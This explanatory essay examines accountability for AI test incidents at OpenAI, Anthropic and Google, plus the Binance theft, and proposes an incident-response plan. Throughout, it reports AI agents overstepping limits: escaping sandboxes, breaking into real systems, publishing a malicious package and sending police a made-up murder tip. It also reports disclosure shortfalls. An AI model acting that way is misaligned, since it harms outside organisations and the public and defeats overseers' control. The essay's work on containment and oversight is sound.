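OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. An earlier alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run.

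### Who has answered for the break-in

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, names two organisations, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 placeholder defendants, but no officer or engineer. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims.

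California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that OpenAI was responsible. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said, as quoted in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). His statement identifies the company, as the Air Canada ruling did, but not the person inside it who should have stopped the test.

OpenAI's own account doesn't identify that person either. It refers to "an internal team" and to leaders, without names or job titles. Companies have good reason not to name on-call staff, who would take the blame for a system that many others built. A company could still name the executive accountable for the tests.

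In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI also said that it had published a detailed report and notified the affected organisations. The company's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on the warning signs. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some of them "could have" led to an earlier response, while in the shorter post it wrote "should have", which comes closer to admitting that somebody failed in a duty.

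Much of the case concerns disclosure, as the cases against Joe Sullivan and Tim Brown did. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. An incident response team may know about all of these incidents but lack the authority to publish any of them. Someone therefore has to be accountable for deciding what to tell outsiders, and a company that fears a lawsuit will be tempted to leave that decision to its lawyers.

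The financial penalty could be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each organisation, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company.

A group of 15 states wants answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps before the end of the month.

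Nobody outside OpenAI has yet published an independent account of what its staff did. METR's investigators worked at the company for six days and had about 1,300 agent transcripts. They took no payment for the assessment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's investigation process and planned changes were outside their scope, so their assessment provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about the on-call decision. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls. The lawsuit could reveal more, although California says OpenAI has refused to hand over detailed information.

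### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a less dramatic problem, closer to what an ordinary company might face. On 9 October 2026 it published a report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. In one test, it asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the police's form to send a tip it had made up.

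Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever approved the instructions owned the first control that failed. A list of forbidden actions is a weak control because its author has to think of everything that might go wrong. Software that blocked the model from sending any form would have stopped the tip even if nobody had foreseen it.

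Philadelphia police marked the false homicide tip from an Anthropic model as spam and did not investigate it. *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the tip does not seem to have diverted police resources. The police were angrier about the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" it, which they called unacceptable. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the complaint was about the time Anthropic took to report the tip.

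Detecting and reporting are separate duties, and a company might give them to different people. If Anthropic took eight weeks to notice the tip and told the police the next day, its monitoring was at fault. If it noticed within a day and then spent eight weeks deciding what to say, the fault lay with whoever was accountable for disclosure. The police's complaint covers both duties, so it doesn't show how much of the two months each one took.

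Anthropic's immediate response was to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is a strong response because it stops useful tests as well as harmful ones. But better monitoring alone won't ensure that somebody calls the police promptly. For that, Anthropic would need a named person with a deadline for making the call, much like OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for pausing a run.

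### Tests in somebody else's environment

Anthropic had already disclosed other incidents on 30 July. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which compares incidents at three laboratories, describes how Claude models took part in simulated hacking exercises in an environment run by another company. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the environment connected to the internet, and some of the models broke into real systems. One model published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, where people outside the exercise could have downloaded it.

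The outside company had left the connection open in these cases, so no agent had to escape. That company was responsible for the faulty configuration, and Anthropic was responsible for the decision to run a model there without its usual safeguards. Either could have checked for a connection before the exercise started by trying to load an ordinary web page from inside the environment. Anthropic has since started checking such environments in advance and has added automatic classifiers that can block suspicious actions, end a task and alert a person.

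Anthropic's search for further incidents was incomplete too. It reviewed 141,006 test sessions, but the first review left some out, and one of those contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September and brought in METR to investigate. A team asked to review all sessions may review only the ones it can find, so a company also needs someone accountable for making sure the list is complete.

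In a similar case in May 2026, the security company Irregular tested Google's Gemini model in an environment that was supposed to be closed. Gemini reached three real organisations, using a guessed password in one case and publicly available credentials in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time and the organisations were notified. The public learned of the incident from the press in September. According to Raftari, Google did not disclose it at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage.

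It is reasonable to consider whether an incident caused damage, but the company whose model broke in is not the best judge of that. The company's evaluator may not be much more independent. Gekker and colleagues, three of whom work for Irregular, disclose that Irregular sells testing and auditing to AI laboratories. Such a supplier has a commercial reason to let its customer decide when to disclose an incident, unless the contract requires the supplier to disclose it.

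### Whether the test team can own security alone

Raftari argues that a laboratory can't leave security solely to the team that runs the sandbox, because a test also depends on shared accounts, package services, cloud systems and monitoring. He proposes four roles with explicit duties:

- A programme owner at the laboratory is accountable for the test as a whole.
- An environment owner at the evaluator looks after the place where the test runs.
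- A security lead checks the containment and can stop the test.
- An incident lead handles notification, evidence and repair.

A small team could combine these roles, as long as everybody knows who holds which.

The incidents provide a rough check on the argument.

| Incident | Who ran the test | What failed first | Who first made it public | Could the test team alone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
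| OpenAI, July | OpenAI | Shared package service | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Probably not |
| Anthropic, false tip | Anthropic | Instructions to the model | Anthropic and the police | Probably |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Anthropic, with an outside company | Network configuration | Anthropic | Yes, with a simple check |
| Google, May | Irregular | Network configuration | The press | Yes, with a simple check |

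OpenAI's case fits Raftari's argument best. The agents' main way out was a service that supplied packages to many research projects. The test team could have hardened each sandbox and still left that route open, because closing it would have affected the service's other users. The people who controlled the service had no particular reason to expect hundreds of agents to use it as a noticeboard.

The other three incidents support it less. A competent test team could have tried the connection or forbidden the model to send forms. The problem was that nobody did a job that plausibly belonged to the test team, and more owners might have made it easier for each to assume that somebody else had checked.

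The argument for dividing responsibility is stronger after prevention fails. A test team cannot watch every shared system, and it has an interest in finishing its test. It also can't decide alone what the company tells the police or a competitor. Based on these cases, the test team can be accountable for the test environment, but someone else needs the power to stop the test, and a third person should have the duty to inform outsiders.

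Even that might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because a security lead with full authority could have drawn the same conclusion from the alert as the on-call staff did. Raftari seems aware of this, because he also proposes fixing stop conditions in advance, and predicts that this would lead to faster containment than leaving the decision to people's discretion. The prediction is testable, but he hasn't tested it. He also plans to count false stops, which matters because a rule that halts ten harmless tests for every dangerous one will soon lose the researchers' support.

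His study is also limited because it has a single author, who worked from public documents, some written by the companies concerned, and had no technical report from Google. He calls the roles a proposed design and draws no conclusions about anyone's personal fault.

### The AI tool at Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism's report on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps needed no AI, and that the new element was the victim's AI rather than any the attackers had.

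Binance owned the tool, but that doesn't establish who inside the company was responsible for it. The department that used the tool may have wanted it to reach many systems, developers may have connected it to them, and the security team may have issued its credentials. If so, each controlled part of the access the hackers gained by hijacking it. To find out who was accountable, an investigator would start with the person who approved the tool's access and ask whether that person could also have withdrawn it.

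The theft is a useful comparison because outsiders deliberately attacked a company that was using AI in its business, as someone might attack the insurer's claims assistant. No outside attacker was involved in the laboratories' cases. The theft also shows why AI shouldn't be blamed for too much. If Segal is right, better control of the tool would have closed one of the hackers' routes, while guarding against the sham interviews required ordinary precautions by recruiters and staff.

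### From laboratories to an insurer

These incidents can show how divided responsibility goes wrong, but not how often it does. They became public because somebody was harmed, a company chose to speak or a journalist found out. If an on-call engineer stopped a similar test in time, there may be no report of it. There is also no comparable set of companies with clearer accountability, so the incidents can't prove that a named owner would have prevented any of them.

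The laboratories are also unusual. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with safeguards off, in a test that rewarded them for breaking into systems. The insurer runs one assistant with its safeguards on and has no research department studying how dangerous it could be, so it doesn't need a Safety Advisory Group. But its assistant still depends on services that other departments run, and its engineers will still get alerts at night that may be false alarms.

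The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked plans for responding to AI incidents third for cost-effectiveness among all the priorities they considered, although such plans did not make the top ten for importance. The insurer could write a short plan based on the laboratories' experience. Under this plan, if the assistant tries to pay an unapproved account more than five times in an hour, the on-call engineer switches the assistant off unless she can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The development lead investigates the cause. The head of claims approves the restart only after the CISO confirms that the team has found the cause and tested a fix. One named person in the legal department notifies customers and regulators of the incident by a fixed deadline.

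A drill would show whether the plan works. On a Sunday night, AppSec could run a test copy of the assistant that attempts ten such payments, and record when the engineer notices, whether she stops it, and when the head of claims hears about it. A false alarm would be worth including too, since an engineer who gets into trouble for stopping a harmless system will hesitate the next time.
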